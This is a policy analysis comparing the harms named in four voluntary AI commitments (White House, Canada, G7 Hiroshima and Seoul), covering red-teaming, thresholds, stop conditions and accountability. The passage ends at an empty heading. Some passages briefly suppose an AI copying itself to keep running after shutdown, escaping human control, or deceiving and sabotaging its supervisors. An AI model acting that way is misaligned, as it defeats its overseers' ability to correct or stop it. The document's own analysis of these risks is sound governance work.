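# Which harms voluntary AI commitments name, from discrimination to catastrophe

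## The four voluntary commitments and the terms for sorting harms

Voluntary AI commitments are public promises by companies about how they will build, test and release AI systems. Governments either negotiate the commitments with companies or write them and invite companies to follow them. Companies face no legal penalty for breaking them. Between July 2023 and May 2024, governments produced four such texts: the White House commitments, Canada's code for generative AI, the G7's Hiroshima code and the Seoul commitments.

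The earliest and latest of the four commitments name different harms. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, seven companies promised in July 2023 to test their models for several kinds of danger, including "societal risks, such as bias and discrimination". Ten months later, sixteen companies accepted the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024, held in the policy database AGORA), which mentions neither bias nor discrimination. The Seoul signatories do repeat an earlier promise to prioritise research on societal risks, meaning effects on groups and institutions, but their version omits the White House's examples of bias, discrimination and privacy. The new undertakings in Seoul concern "severe risks", which the text does not list.

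People disagree about whether that was a sensible narrowing or a loss, partly because the terms are less precise than they seem.

### The texts in order of date

President Joe Biden's administration brokered the White House commitments. On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises, which the law firm Jones Day described as non-binding in *Leading Technology Companies Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023). Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple followed in July 2024, as the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

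The promises about particular models cover only generative models (those that produce text, images or other content) more powerful than any on the market in July 2023, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. Read literally, the testing promise therefore did not cover the models the public was using at the time. The companies intended their promises to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues, and the White House called them a "bridge to government action".

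Canada's code came next, on 27 September 2023. François-Philippe Champagne, the industry minister, announced it with immediate effect, according to the Government of Canada's *Minister Champagne launches voluntary code of conduct relating to advanced generative AI* (2023). Its signatories are a rather different group. The list published with the code has 46 names, including the bank CIBC, the telephone company TELUS, the research institutes Mila and Vector, and the model developer Cohere (Government of Canada, 2023). OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft are not on it, although the Government of Canada's *Frequently asked questions for the Voluntary Code of Conduct* gives ChatGPT, Bard and Llama, products of three of those firms, as good examples of what the code is for.

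The Canadian code covers generative systems with general-purpose capabilities, and adds duties for systems open to the public. It divides the work between developers, who build a system, and managers, who run it. If a chatbot gives people wrong health advice, the manager should notice and report it, and the developer should track the report and update the system. Signing the code does not change existing legal duties, such as those under Canada's privacy statute. The government meant the code as a stopgap until Parliament passed the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. That bill died when the parliamentary session ended ahead of the 2025 election, according to *The legal landscape of generative AI in Canada* by the law firm MLT Aikins. The OECD (2026) still lists the code as a voluntary commitment.

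The leaders of the G7, a group of large advanced economies, issued the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* on 30 October 2023 (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *G7 Leaders' Statement on the Hiroshima AI Process*, 2023). No company signed the Hiroshima code. The leaders addressed it to any organisation that develops the most advanced AI systems, including universities and public bodies, but did not define that category of systems further. They called the code "voluntary guidance" to use while governments work out more lasting rules, and left each jurisdiction free to apply it in its own way.

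The British and South Korean governments secured the Seoul commitments on 21 May 2024, at the start of the AI Seoul Summit, which followed Britain's Bletchley Park summit six months earlier. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists the signatories as Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google (with Google DeepMind), G42, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025. The commitments are voluntary and apply only to frontier AI, which the text defines.

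In a press release, the UK government presented the Seoul commitments as building on the White House and Hiroshima texts, so everyone involved knew about the earlier lists of harms. In the same release, Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, put bias among the industry's "most pressing concerns", but the commitments he was endorsing do not contain the word.

### Testing, thresholds and the promise to stop

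All four texts include red-teaming, which means testing a system by trying to make it cause or assist harm. Testers might press a chatbot for instructions on making a nerve agent, or look for ways to make a recruitment assistant reject applicants because of their ethnicity. The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, distinguishes red-teaming from general safety evaluation in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026). Safety evaluation assesses what a system can do and what effects it might have, while red-teamers search for weaknesses and openings for misuse.

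A red team mostly finds the kinds of problems it looks for, so its instructions matter. The White House signatories promised to give significant attention in their red-teaming to five areas, one of which includes bias and discrimination. In Seoul, the companies affirmed red-teaming "for severe and novel threats".

"Frontier AI" in the Seoul text means highly capable general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. Because this standard is relative, a model can be frontier AI at its release and fall out of the category a year later without changing. The World Internet Conference's wider definition also includes models at the frontier of a specialised domain and robots that run on such models. The choice of definition affects which harms a pledge can cover. The Seoul definition excludes a small image generator adapted to produce sexual deepfakes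 (fake sexual images of real people) and an old program that scores job applicants to rank them.

The central promise in Seoul was to publish a safety framework, which sets out the severe risks a company tracks and what it will do about them. Some companies already had such policies. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, dates the first to September 2023 in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

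Suppose a company writes a framework under the Seoul commitments, as they appear in AGORA's copy, and decides to track the risk that its model helps someone make a biological weapon. It sets a threshold, a stated level of capability or risk at which it must act. This might be the point at which the model could guide a person with no laboratory training through producing a dangerous pathogen. The company tests the model before release, and during training where appropriate, to see how close it is to the threshold. If the model reaches it, the company adds safeguards, such as training the model to refuse such requests or protecting its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. The company then estimates the remaining risk, and if that is below the threshold, work can continue.

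The companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard brings the risk low enough. This is the strongest promise in any of the four texts, although the company makes nearly every judgement on which it depends. Governments and other "trusted actors" may contribute to the choice of thresholds. The company has to explain how it chose them and give specific examples of intolerable situations, and it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold.

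The stop condition applies only where a company has set a threshold. The Seoul text does not prevent a company from setting one for discrimination, but if it sets none, no amount of discrimination will trigger the promise to stop. The Hiroshima code has a broader prohibition, under which organisations should not develop or deploy systems in ways that undermine democratic values or pose substantial risks to human rights. However, it provides no thresholds or procedure for deciding when a system has breached that prohibition.

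### Three ways of sorting a harm

Harms differ in when they occur, how bad they are, and what causes them. Debate about these pledges tends to treat these three differences as one scale, with present harms at one end and catastrophic risks at the other.

People usually sort harms by time first. Present harms are those already documented from AI in use, such as discrimination, loss of privacy, deception and sexual deepfakes. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone examined the related habit of dividing AI research into "near-term" and "long-term" issues. They found that the two labels combine four things: how advanced the AI is, how far off its effects are, how certain those effects are, and how extreme. Each is a matter of degree and can vary separately from the others. For example, unjust decisions by systems already in use might produce inequality that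 lasts for generations, which would be a long-term effect of present technology.

The bundling has led people to argue past one another. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI with survey data showing that experts did not expect it soon, but Bostrom's argument did not depend on it arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the two men disagreed about how important it was to work on the danger now and how much progress was possible.

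Severity is also ambiguous, because a harm can be severe for each victim or severe in total. A sexual deepfake may wreck one person's life, while a biased credit model may harm each applicant only slightly but do great damage across millions of them. The Seoul text uses "severe risk" for risks that would be intolerable if not adequately reduced. This describes a reaction to the harm rather than its type or size, so it leaves open which kind of severity counts. When ministers at the summit took up the phrase the next day, their example was help with building biological and chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Specialists group these with radiological and nuclear weapons under the abbreviation CBRN.

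"Catastrophic risk" is a narrower term, meaning a risk of very large loss of life or damage, or of losing control of AI. Some laws give it numerical limits. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developers' intentions in ways people cannot correct or stop.

The last way to sort harms is by cause. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use includes cyberattacks and biological weapons, malfunctions include unreliability and loss of control, and systemic risks include effects on jobs and human autonomy. Systemic risks are largely harms from ordinary use, where nobody attacks anything and the system does roughly what its makers intended. Discrimination is hard to place in this scheme, because a hiring model that marks women down because past employers did so can be seen either as malfunctioning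 or as reproducing its data faithfully. None of the report's eight risk headings is specifically about discrimination.

One case shows that a harm's timing, severity and cause are separate distinctions. Suppose criminals use an AI model to find a flaw in a hospital's network and then shut the network down. The danger is present because attackers could attempt this now, and it is severe because patients may die. Anyone who divides harms into "present" and "severe" would therefore have to put the attack in both categories. The cause of the attack is misuse. If the hospital's own AI agent shut down the same network by mistake, the timing and damage would be the same, but the cause would be a malfunction, and a safeguard against criminals would not prevent it.

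Even careful classifications mix distinctions such as cause and magnitude. A World Internet Conference report sorts the risks of frontier AI into five areas. It names one for a cause (misuse and crime) and another for a magnitude (catastrophic and existential risks), so a large enough biological attack would belong in both. The report lists misuse, damage to the reliability of information and failures of critical systems among the risks that have already done considerable harm, and describes the conditions that could set off a catastrophe as insufficiently understood. This difference in certainty may be a good reason to treat the risks differently, but it does not mean the better-documented ones are mild.

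### Who answers to whom

One section of the Seoul text opens by stating that organisations "are accountable for safely developing and deploying" their frontier systems. Scholars of public administration use the word more strictly. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor in that field, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A more recent study, *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, breaks the concept down in much the same way. This report reduces it to four questions: who answers, to whom, for what, and with what consequence?

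Publishing information is not enough under this definition, since no particular body has to examine it. Voluntary pledges can qualify, because Bovens allows an actor to take on the obligation itself, as with a voluntary audit. He also accepts informal consequences, such as bad publicity, as long as some consequence is possible.

The Seoul commitments make clear that the company is accountable, but it is much less clear to whom. Below the sentence about accountability, the companies promise internal governance, assigned roles and sufficient resources, so each company answers first to itself. They also promise to inform the public, with an exception for sensitive commercial information, and to share more detail with their home governments where appropriate. The commitments give no outside body a right to question the companies or to judge their answers.

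The 2023 texts go slightly further in places. The Canadian code includes third-party audits of public systems before release, and the G7 leaders committed to developing monitoring tools, but neither text sets up a forum that can impose anything.

The consequences are therefore reputational. The Seoul signatories were to publish their frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025. In December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with a published policy, out of twenty that had signed by then. The Seoul text sets no penalty for failing to publish one.

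The harms a commitment lists affect what a company can be held accountable for. A journalist can cite the White House text and ask a signatory what its red team found about discrimination. Under the Seoul text, the journalist can cite a general promise to research societal risks and whatever thresholds the company chose to set.

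## Which harms each text names

The Hiroshima code names all ten harms in the table below, the White House commitments name seven, the Canadian code names four and the Seoul commitments name none. The promises attached to a named harm vary widely. A company may promise to test its models for the harm, publish what it finds, research the subject, or hold back a model because of it. Some harms appear only in a preamble and carry no duty.

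The entries in the table come from the White House, Government of Canada and G7 documents and from AGORA's copy of the Seoul commitments. The table lists a duty for a harm only where the text connects the two. General duties, which could apply to any of the harms, are in the last row.

| Harm | White House commitments | Canadian code | Hiroshima code | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Testing, public reporting, research | Testing and mitigation before release | Testing, public reporting, research, data checks | Nothing |
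| Privacy | Research | Mention | Testing, public reporting, research, data safeguards | Nothing |
| Disinformation and deception | Labelling of audio and visual content | Mention, labelling | Testing, research, labelling | Labelling of audio and visual content |
| Harm to children | Mention | Nothing | Research | Nothing |
| CBRN | Testing (nuclear omitted) | Nothing | Testing | Nothing |
| Cyberattack | Testing | Nothing | Testing | Nothing |
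| Control of physical systems | Testing | Nothing | Testing | Nothing |
| Self-replication or other loss of control | Testing | Nothing | Testing | Nothing |
| Environmental harm | Nothing | Mention | Mention | Nothing |
| Intellectual property | Nothing | Nothing | Research, safeguards | Nothing |
| Any harm (general duties) | Testing for misuse | Assessment of foreseeable harms, proportionate mitigation | Mitigation; a prohibition with no threshold | Testing for "severe and novel threats"; research on "societal risks"; stop condition at thresholds the company sets |

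"Cyberattack" here means an attack someone carries out with the help of AI. As a separate matter, all four texts expect companies to protect their own systems from attack.

### Five areas for testing in the White House text

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 agreed to look for five things when red-teaming a new model. The first is whether it makes biological, chemical or radiological weapons easier to design, obtain or use. The second is whether it helps with hacking, from finding a flaw in software to exploiting it. The third is what it can do when it operates other software, including whether it can control physical systems, and the fourth is whether it can copy itself. The fifth is societal risks, such as bias and discrimination.

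A model that could copy itself to other computers might keep running after its developers shut the original down. Self-copying is the only item on the White House list that bears directly on loss of control. None of the four texts mentions that a model might also deceive the people supervising it or sabotage their work.

The list omits nuclear weapons without explanation. The omission probably matters little, since the same commitment covers national security concerns in general. The item on hacking includes the qualification that the same skills are useful for defence and that a developer may have good reason to include them in a product. There is no similar allowance for weapons or discrimination.

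Deception is not one of the five areas, but the companies promised to develop watermarks or provenance data (a record of where a file came from) so that people can tell when AI made a sound recording, picture or video. Although the commitments don't use the words "fraud" or "deception", AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) reproduces the White House's fact sheet from the same day, which says this measure reduces "the dangers of fraud and deception".

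Labelling only partly addresses deception. The promise does not cover text, so a chatbot could produce an unmarked false news story. The label must identify the service or model that made the content but need not identify the user. Labels also help only where the harm depends on fooling someone. A sexual deepfake hurts the person it depicts even if every viewer knows it is fake, and none of the four texts names sexual deepfakes.

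The White House text covers discrimination more fully than any other harm. Besides testing for it, companies promise to discuss fairness and bias in a public report on each significant new model and to prioritize research on avoiding bias. Privacy appears only as a research subject and a general aim. Children are mentioned in the introduction and in a list of aims under the research heading. The public reports should also include the results of tests for other dangers, but companies may omit findings on dangerous capabilities if disclosing them would be irresponsible. This exception is reasonable for weapons research, and it means outsiders can expect to learn more about a model's biases than about the information it can provide about pathogens.

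The testing promise commits companies to look for problems and disclose their testing procedures, but it does not specify what they must do about a problem they find. The fact sheet in AGORA goes further on bias and privacy than the commitments it summarises. According to the fact sheet, the companies commit to "rolling out AI that mitigates" these dangers. In the commitments, they recognise the importance of avoiding bias, promise research, and agree in general terms to manage AI's risks.

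The eight companies that joined in September 2023 signed a slightly different text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*. It covers the same five areas, but companies only have to address each one where it is relevant to the model's capabilities and intended use. This makes sense for a company like Adobe, whose image generators are unlikely to help anyone break into a network, but it also allows a company to decide that discrimination is irrelevant to its product.

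The September version is wider in another respect. Its promises about particular models apply to any model more powerful than the company's own current best, rather than the best on the market, so a small developer's new flagship would be covered even if it were much less powerful than GPT-4.

Neither version names environmental harm or intellectual property among its harms. Climate change comes up only as a problem AI might help solve. In the White House text, "intellectual property" refers to the companies' own model weights, which they promise to guard against theft.

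### Seven risks in the Hiroshima code

The G7 text, published three months after the White House list, copies much of it, in places almost word for word, and extends it to seven risks. It adds nuclear weapons to the first item and notes that AI might help non-state groups acquire such weapons. The item on physical systems now includes interference with critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, and the item on self-replication includes models that train other models.

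Two of the seven are new. The first is threats to democratic values and human rights, for which the G7 code gives disinformation and harm to privacy as examples. Developers are therefore meant to test for disinformation as well as label it. A red team working from the code might try to make a model write a thousand false but plausible posts about a polling station closing early. The White House text does not specifically call for such a test.

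The other new item is the risk that one event sets off "a chain reaction with considerable negative effects", reaching as far as an entire city, field of activity or community. The code gives no example, but one might be trading systems at several banks that react to the same false report, each selling because the others are selling. This item describes how far damage could spread rather than what would cause it, so it overlaps with the rest of the list, and a cyberattack on a port, for example, could belong under two or three headings.

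The Hiroshima code has much more on privacy than the other texts. Privacy appears in two of the seven test areas and in the provisions on public reports and research. The code also encourages organisations to train and test their systems to keep them from revealing confidential data, and to publish their policies on personal data and user prompts. It encourages safeguards for copyrighted material, and is the only one of the four texts to treat copyright infringement as a harm that AI developers might cause. Its research priorities include protecting children, and the same passage briefly mentions environmental and climate impacts as risks that organisations should work to manage.

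The G7 code attaches mostly mild duties to this long list. Organisations should "devote attention" to the seven risks "as appropriate", in proportion to the risk. They should also adopt measures to reduce the risks they identify, which the White House signatories do not clearly promise in their testing commitment. The code does not specify how much reduction is enough.

*Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, 2025) finds that the code's lack of specificity limits its practical use. It recommends a fuller list of typical risks, including inaccurate output, fake content and changes to the job market, and a way of classifying systems by their potential for harm, perhaps modelled on the EU's AI Act. Job losses would be an addition, since none of the four texts names them as a harm. But a longer list would not solve the lack of specificity. Developers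 already know from the code that they should think about discrimination, but it gives them no indication of how much is too much. Of the two recommendations, only classifying systems comes close to providing one.

The G7 leaders called the code a living document and promised to review it. *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline from the Center for AI and Digital Policy that runs to spring 2026, still lists the October 2023 text as the code and shows no revised version. The seven risks are therefore those that governments had in mind in 2023.

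### Bias, deception and privacy in the Canadian code

The Canadian code describes the dangers of generative AI in its preamble, which covers bias, privacy, deception, and risks to health and safety. It is more concrete about deception than the White House text, warning that realistic video or an imitation of a real person's voice could mislead people on a scale that damages elections or the courts. A table of measures then sets out who should do what, but the code has no list of test areas.

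Only some of these dangers have a specific measure. For bias, developers should check their training data, then test for biased output and reduce it before release. For deception, developers of systems open to the public should provide a free and reliable way to detect what the system generated. Managers should make clear that a system is an AI if people could mistake it for a human.

Canada's voluntary code has no separate measure for privacy. Its preamble mentions privacy and refers to a statement by the G7's privacy regulators.

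Canada's industry department, ISED, heard from 92 groups and individuals while preparing the code, and summarised their views in *What We Heard*. Some wanted the code to cover privacy, copyright and environmental sustainability. Others objected that Canada already had laws on these subjects, and that adding voluntary guidance to them would cause confusion. The final code leaves out copyright, mentions privacy, and includes environmental sustainability among the priorities that signatories should have when they develop AI.

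The argument from existing law is somewhat persuasive, but the government did not apply it consistently. Canadian law also prohibits discrimination, yet the government still included two measures on bias.

The code does not mention weapons or loss of control. Some people ISED consulted had stressed the security threats that more capable "frontier systems" might pose in future, and some wanted the code to apply only to those systems. The final text addresses such dangers through a general duty. Developers and managers should assess the harms they can reasonably foresee, including those from malicious use, and developers should create proportionate safeguards.

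An earlier version was more specific about what to look for. AGORA's *Canadian Guardrails for Generative AI* (2023) reproduces the draft that the government published for consultation in August 2023. Its examples of malicious use were impersonating real people and "spearfishing", meaning fraudulent messages aimed at a particular person, and its examples of inappropriate use were medical and legal advice. The final measures give no such examples. They may therefore cover more, since nobody can argue that a harm is excluded because it is unlike the examples, but a company that would rather not look for a particular harm has less to prompt it to do so.

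Under the draft held by AGORA, everyone from the developer to the operator was to assess and reduce biased output, but in the final code only developers have that duty. Managers have measures under all of the code's six principles except "Fairness and Equity". This omission matters because bias often shows up only once an organisation applies a general model to its own customers or job applicants.

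ISED's *Implementation guide for managers of Artificial intelligence systems* later partly closed the gap. It suggests that managers ask suppliers for bias test results and check how well a system performs for different demographic groups. It also adds privacy, misinformation and effects on children as considerations. These are suggestions, though, and the guide describes itself as "not a checklist".

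### Severity without a list in Seoul

The Seoul commitments cover harms based on severity and let companies decide which ones qualify. Companies promise to red-team for "severe and novel threats", set thresholds for "severe risks", and prioritise research on "societal risks", but none of these phrases identifies a type of harm.

The testing promise is also ambiguous. If a threat must be both severe and novel, companies need not test for old harms such as discrimination, however serious they become. If a threat can be either severe or novel, large-scale discrimination would qualify. AGORA's copy of the text does not clarify which reading is correct.

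Signatories do take on some duties that relate to particular harms without naming them. They promise to help users recognise AI-generated audio and visual content, the same remedy for deception as in the White House text, with the same limits. They also promise to report publicly on what their models can and cannot do, and on where people should and should not use them. A report could meet that promise whether it discusses bias thoroughly or not at all.

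Under one clause, the thresholds a company sets should align with relevant international agreements to which its home government is a party. The clause does not tell the company which thresholds to set, so it does not supply a list of harms. Many governments have signed the treaty banning biological weapons, which would make it awkward for a company to set a lenient threshold for help with making them. But many of the same governments have also signed the convention against racial discrimination, so the clause does not favour one kind of harm over the other.

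The promise not to develop or deploy models refers to risks above thresholds that the company has defined in advance. The UK government's announcement, *Global AI companies agree safety commitments*, made the promise sound broader. It said companies would not develop or deploy models "if the risks cannot be sufficiently mitigated", which a reader could easily take to mean all serious risks.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that most companies' safety frameworks focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, advanced cyber capabilities and autonomous behaviour. A minority also cover harms such as unlawful discrimination at scale or child sexual exploitation.

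### Discrimination and biological weapons compared

Suppose a developer releases a general-purpose model more capable than any other on the market, and a letting agency uses it to rank people applying for flats. The model ranks applicants with African names below others with the same income and references.

Under the White House commitments, a developer should test a model for discrimination before release and discuss the subject in its public report. Anyone who suspects a problem can check the report to see whether the developer looked for it. If the developer found bias, reported it honestly and released the model anyway, it would be hard to identify a specific promise it had broken.

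The Canadian code requires more in this case. The developer should have tested for biased output and taken steps to reduce it before release. If the letting agency is also a signatory, it should consider what harm its use of the system could foreseeably do, and it has a manager's duty to monitor and report. The other three texts place no duties on the agency because they are addressed to developers. Habuka and Socol de la Osa criticise the Hiroshima code for this and suggest extending it to organisations that deploy and use AI.

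Under the Hiroshima code, developers should test for discrimination, reduce it, and report on it. The code also encourages measures to keep harmful bias out of training data. Arguably, developers should not release a model that discriminates, because the code includes a general prohibition on systems that are particularly harmful to communities.

Under the Seoul commitments, developers promise to assess their models' risks, taking account of foreseeable uses, and to research societal risks. A developer could keep both promises without testing for racial bias. It also promises not to develop or deploy a model if it can't keep the risks below its thresholds, but this covers discrimination only if the developer has set a threshold for it.

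The same model might also be able to guide someone with little training through making a biological weapon. Signatories of the White House commitments should have red-teamed for this, checking whether the model makes the task easier than it would otherwise be. Answers that contain only textbook facts would therefore not be alarming. The developer should report publicly on its testing but may leave out dangerous details. As with discrimination, the commitments contain no explicit promise to withhold the model.

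The Hiroshima code has nearly the same provision on testing. It also says that organisations should not develop or deploy systems in ways that facilitate terrorism. This seems to cover this model if anyone with terrorist aims could use it.

The Government of Canada's code does not mention biological weapons, so it covers them only if the developer could reasonably foresee the danger. By September 2023 it would have been hard to argue that a developer could not, since the White House had put the risk first on a published list two months earlier. The developer would then have to assess the risk and provide safeguards against it. The code gives less guidance on how to do this than it does for bias, where it specifies work on the training data and testing before release.

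The Seoul text does not mention biological weapons, but most signatories track them in practice. They are therefore the harm most likely to trigger the commitment not to develop or deploy a model if its risks cannot be kept below set thresholds.

On paper, the White House and Canadian texts are more demanding about discrimination than about biological weapons. The Seoul commitments name neither harm, and companies treat the two differently under them because of the thresholds they choose.

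### Breadth and the strength of the duty

Companies have mostly promised to pay attention to many harms, but to stop only for a few that they choose themselves. The White House signatories give "significant attention" to five areas, and organisations that follow the Hiroshima code devote attention to seven. Only the Seoul text ties refusing to release a model to a threshold that the company has set beforehand.

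This tendency does not always hold. The Canadian code is narrow and has no explicit stop condition, yet its signatories commit to having the mitigations needed for safe operation in place before they deploy a system. That comes close to a promise not to release an unsafe system, but it is weakened because the measures need only be "proportionate" and the code does not define safe operation.

The prohibition in the G7's Hiroshima text is the most serious exception to the pattern. It rules out as "not acceptable" building or releasing advanced systems in ways that erode democracy, badly hurt particular people or communities, help terrorists and other criminals, or seriously endanger safety, security or human rights. If organisations followed it literally, the broadest of the four texts would also be the strictest, because it would forbid release over both present harms and catastrophic risks.

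Read strictly, this sentence in the code would prohibit most of the industry's products, because nearly any capable model helps some criminals. A system that writes good business letters, for example, also writes good fraudulent ones. A looser reading would cover only systems that are designed for crime or unusually useful for it, and would permit nearly all of those products. A developer that wants to comply has to choose a point between these extremes, and the code gives no criterion for choosing it.

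The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, the form on which organisations report their compliance, begins with a question about how they define or classify different types of risk, "such as unreasonable risks". Each organisation therefore decides for itself which risks are unreasonable, much as signatories of the Seoul commitments set their own thresholds. But Seoul signatories have also promised to publish their thresholds in advance and to stop if a model crosses one. A company that changes its mind under commercial pressure then has to do so publicly or risk someone comparing the model with the threshold.

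The vaguer prohibition does have one advantage over the Seoul stop condition, in that it also covers harms the company has not chosen to track. If a model caused a serious harm that no one had predicted, a critic could still argue that its developer should not have released it. The developer might disagree, and there is no agreed test to settle the argument, but the developer could not reply that the harm was outside its framework.

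Even a mild duty may have more effect than its wording suggests. Habuka and Socol de la Osa point out that codes without legal force can become reference points in private contracts and influence decisions about civil liability. If the rejected tenants went to court, the Hiroshima code would be much more useful to them than the Seoul commitments, because their lawyers could cite it as evidence that careful developers test for discrimination.

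A text could in principle name a wide range of harms and still make strong commitments about them. For example, a company could set a threshold for discrimination by promising not to release a model if it recommends equally qualified applicants from one ethnic group less than 80% as often as those from another. People would argue about the figure and which tasks to test, as they do about thresholds for biological risk, but an outsider could check the result. None of the four texts requires a company to set such a figure for discrimination or any other named harm.

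## How the Seoul text came to concentrate on severe risks

The Seoul commitments are clearly based on the White House text. Near the start of AGORA's copy, the companies affirm eight "current best practices", which are the eight White House headings in their original order. Most of the headings have been shortened, and the cuts include every reference to bias, discrimination and privacy. British government papers from October 2023 explain part of this change.

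### The eight White House promises in their Seoul form

| Promise | White House heading, July 2023 | Seoul wording, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Areas including "misuse, societal risks, and national security concerns", with biology and hacking as examples | "Severe and novel threats" |
| Information sharing | Among companies and governments, about safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards | No mention of partners or subjects |
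| Security of model weights | Safeguards against hackers and insiders | The same |
| Reporting of flaws | Incentives for outsiders to find and report them | The same |
| Labelling | Audio and visual content, with provenance data, watermarks or both | Audio and visual content, with no mention of methods |
| Public reports | Capabilities, limitations and suitable uses, including "effects on fairness and bias" | Capabilities, limitations and suitable uses |
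| Research | Societal risks of AI, including bias, discrimination and privacy | Societal risks of frontier AI |
| Beneficial uses | "Society's greatest challenges" | "The world's greatest challenges" |

Many of these cuts look like ordinary shortening. In the White House text, the headings on labelling, public reports and research each end with a phrase that begins with "including". The Seoul sentence omits that phrase in all three cases. An editor who had to fit eight headings into one sentence might well have cut these phrases whatever they contained. The cuts removed mentions of fairness, discrimination and privacy, but also of watermarking, which was hardly controversial.

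The drafters changed the red-teaming commitment more deliberately. They added "for severe and novel threats", and neither adjective appears in the White House text. If they had only shortened the commitment, it would have promised to red-team frontier models without specifying what for. The new phrase replaced the references to biology and hacking as well as those to societal risks. However, companies could bring biology and hacking back by setting thresholds for them, and most later did.

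The White House kept all eight headings of its commitments, with their references to bias and privacy, when eight more companies signed in September 2023. The narrowing to severe risks therefore came during the following eight months.

The effect of the Seoul text's focus on severe risks depended on whether a company had already signed the White House text. Nine of the sixteen Seoul signatories had, and nothing in the Seoul commitments released them from it. The other seven accepted only the shorter Seoul version. They were G42, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai.

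### The scope of the Bletchley summit

The concentration on severe risks goes back to Britain's plans for the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023, which the government set out in its introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023). The introduction defined AI safety as preventing and mitigating harms from AI, including psychological and economic harms to individuals or groups, a broad definition that easily covers discrimination.

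The government chose two categories from this wide range of risks for the summit. One was misuse, such as someone using new AI capabilities to help carry out a biological attack or cyberattack. The other was loss of control over advanced systems. The government argued that these risks were new, were most likely to arise at the frontier, and urgently needed discussion between countries.

It mentioned misinformation, bias, discrimination and mass automation as "wider societal risks", and denied that it was minimising them. It considered them "best addressed by the existing international processes that are underway" and by each country's own policies. It cited international work, including that of the OECD, the Council of Europe and the G7's Hiroshima process, and its own domestic white paper on AI regulation.

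That white paper was part of a light-touch approach in which existing British regulators dealt with AI where people used it. This works fairly well for a biased recruitment tool, because recruitment is already regulated, but badly for a general-purpose model that could help people make a pathogen, since the danger comes from the model itself, whoever uses it.

Ian Hogarth, who chaired the government's Frontier AI Taskforce, gave a slightly different reason. In a UK government press release from the week before the summit, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, he said that frontier AI had been chosen as the focus "very deliberately" because these models were the most capable. This explains the choice of models better than the choice of harms, since a highly capable model can also discriminate.

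The Seoul commitments also take their definition of frontier AI almost word for word from the scope paper, so the two summits share wording as well as general priorities.

Bletchley's programme, also titled *AI Safety Summit* (2023), included some societal risks. One of its four sessions on the risks of frontier AI was about the technology's integration into society, and the topics listed were election disruption, bias, crime and online safety, and global inequality.

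Marietje Schaake of the Stanford Cyber Policy Institute chaired the session. Its published conclusions, in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), were much stronger than the scope paper. They described the societal risks of known frontier AI as "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". They also called for clearer guidance on how existing rules apply to AI, and for technical evaluations that measure a model's effects on society in the setting where people use it.

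Michelle Donelan, Britain's technology secretary, chaired another session on what developers should do as their models become more capable. Topics included risk thresholds and advance commitments to particular safeguards. The conclusions were that company policies should improve within "months, not years", and that they were no substitute for government standards and regulation.

Six months later, the Seoul commitments delivered much of what Donelan's session had asked of companies, but much less of what Schaake's session had requested. The promise to research societal risks is relevant to those requests, but it does not commit anyone to the evaluations Schaake and her colleagues wanted.

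### Thresholds and bias tests in the same British paper

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), published five days before the Bletchley summit, recommended both thresholds and tests for bias, so one did not have to replace the other. It listed nine practices that AI companies could adopt, and the government stressed that it was not requiring any particular combination.

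The first practice was "responsible capability scaling", which means increasing a model's capabilities only as fast as one can manage the risks. Its steps, including setting thresholds in advance, are nearly the same as those in the Seoul commitments, except for the last. The paper advised companies to prepare to pause if a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready, whereas in the Seoul text they promise to stop.

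Six more practices came from the promises companies made at the White House in July. The government expanded on these promises, which the Seoul drafters later shortened. It suggested testing models for societal harms, such as discriminatory influence on decisions or content that reinforces stereotypes. The research subjects it listed included bias, privacy, false information, fraud and online child sexual abuse. It also wanted outside evaluators to include experts on fairness and psychological harm as well as catastrophic risk. The last two practices on its list were monitoring for misuse and controlling what goes into training data.

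In October 2023, British officials saw no conflict between asking companies for thresholds and asking them to test for bias. By May 2024, they had obtained a firm promise about thresholds but none about bias tests, even though the companies doing most frontier AI development had already agreed to such tests in Washington.

### The severe risks that ministers named

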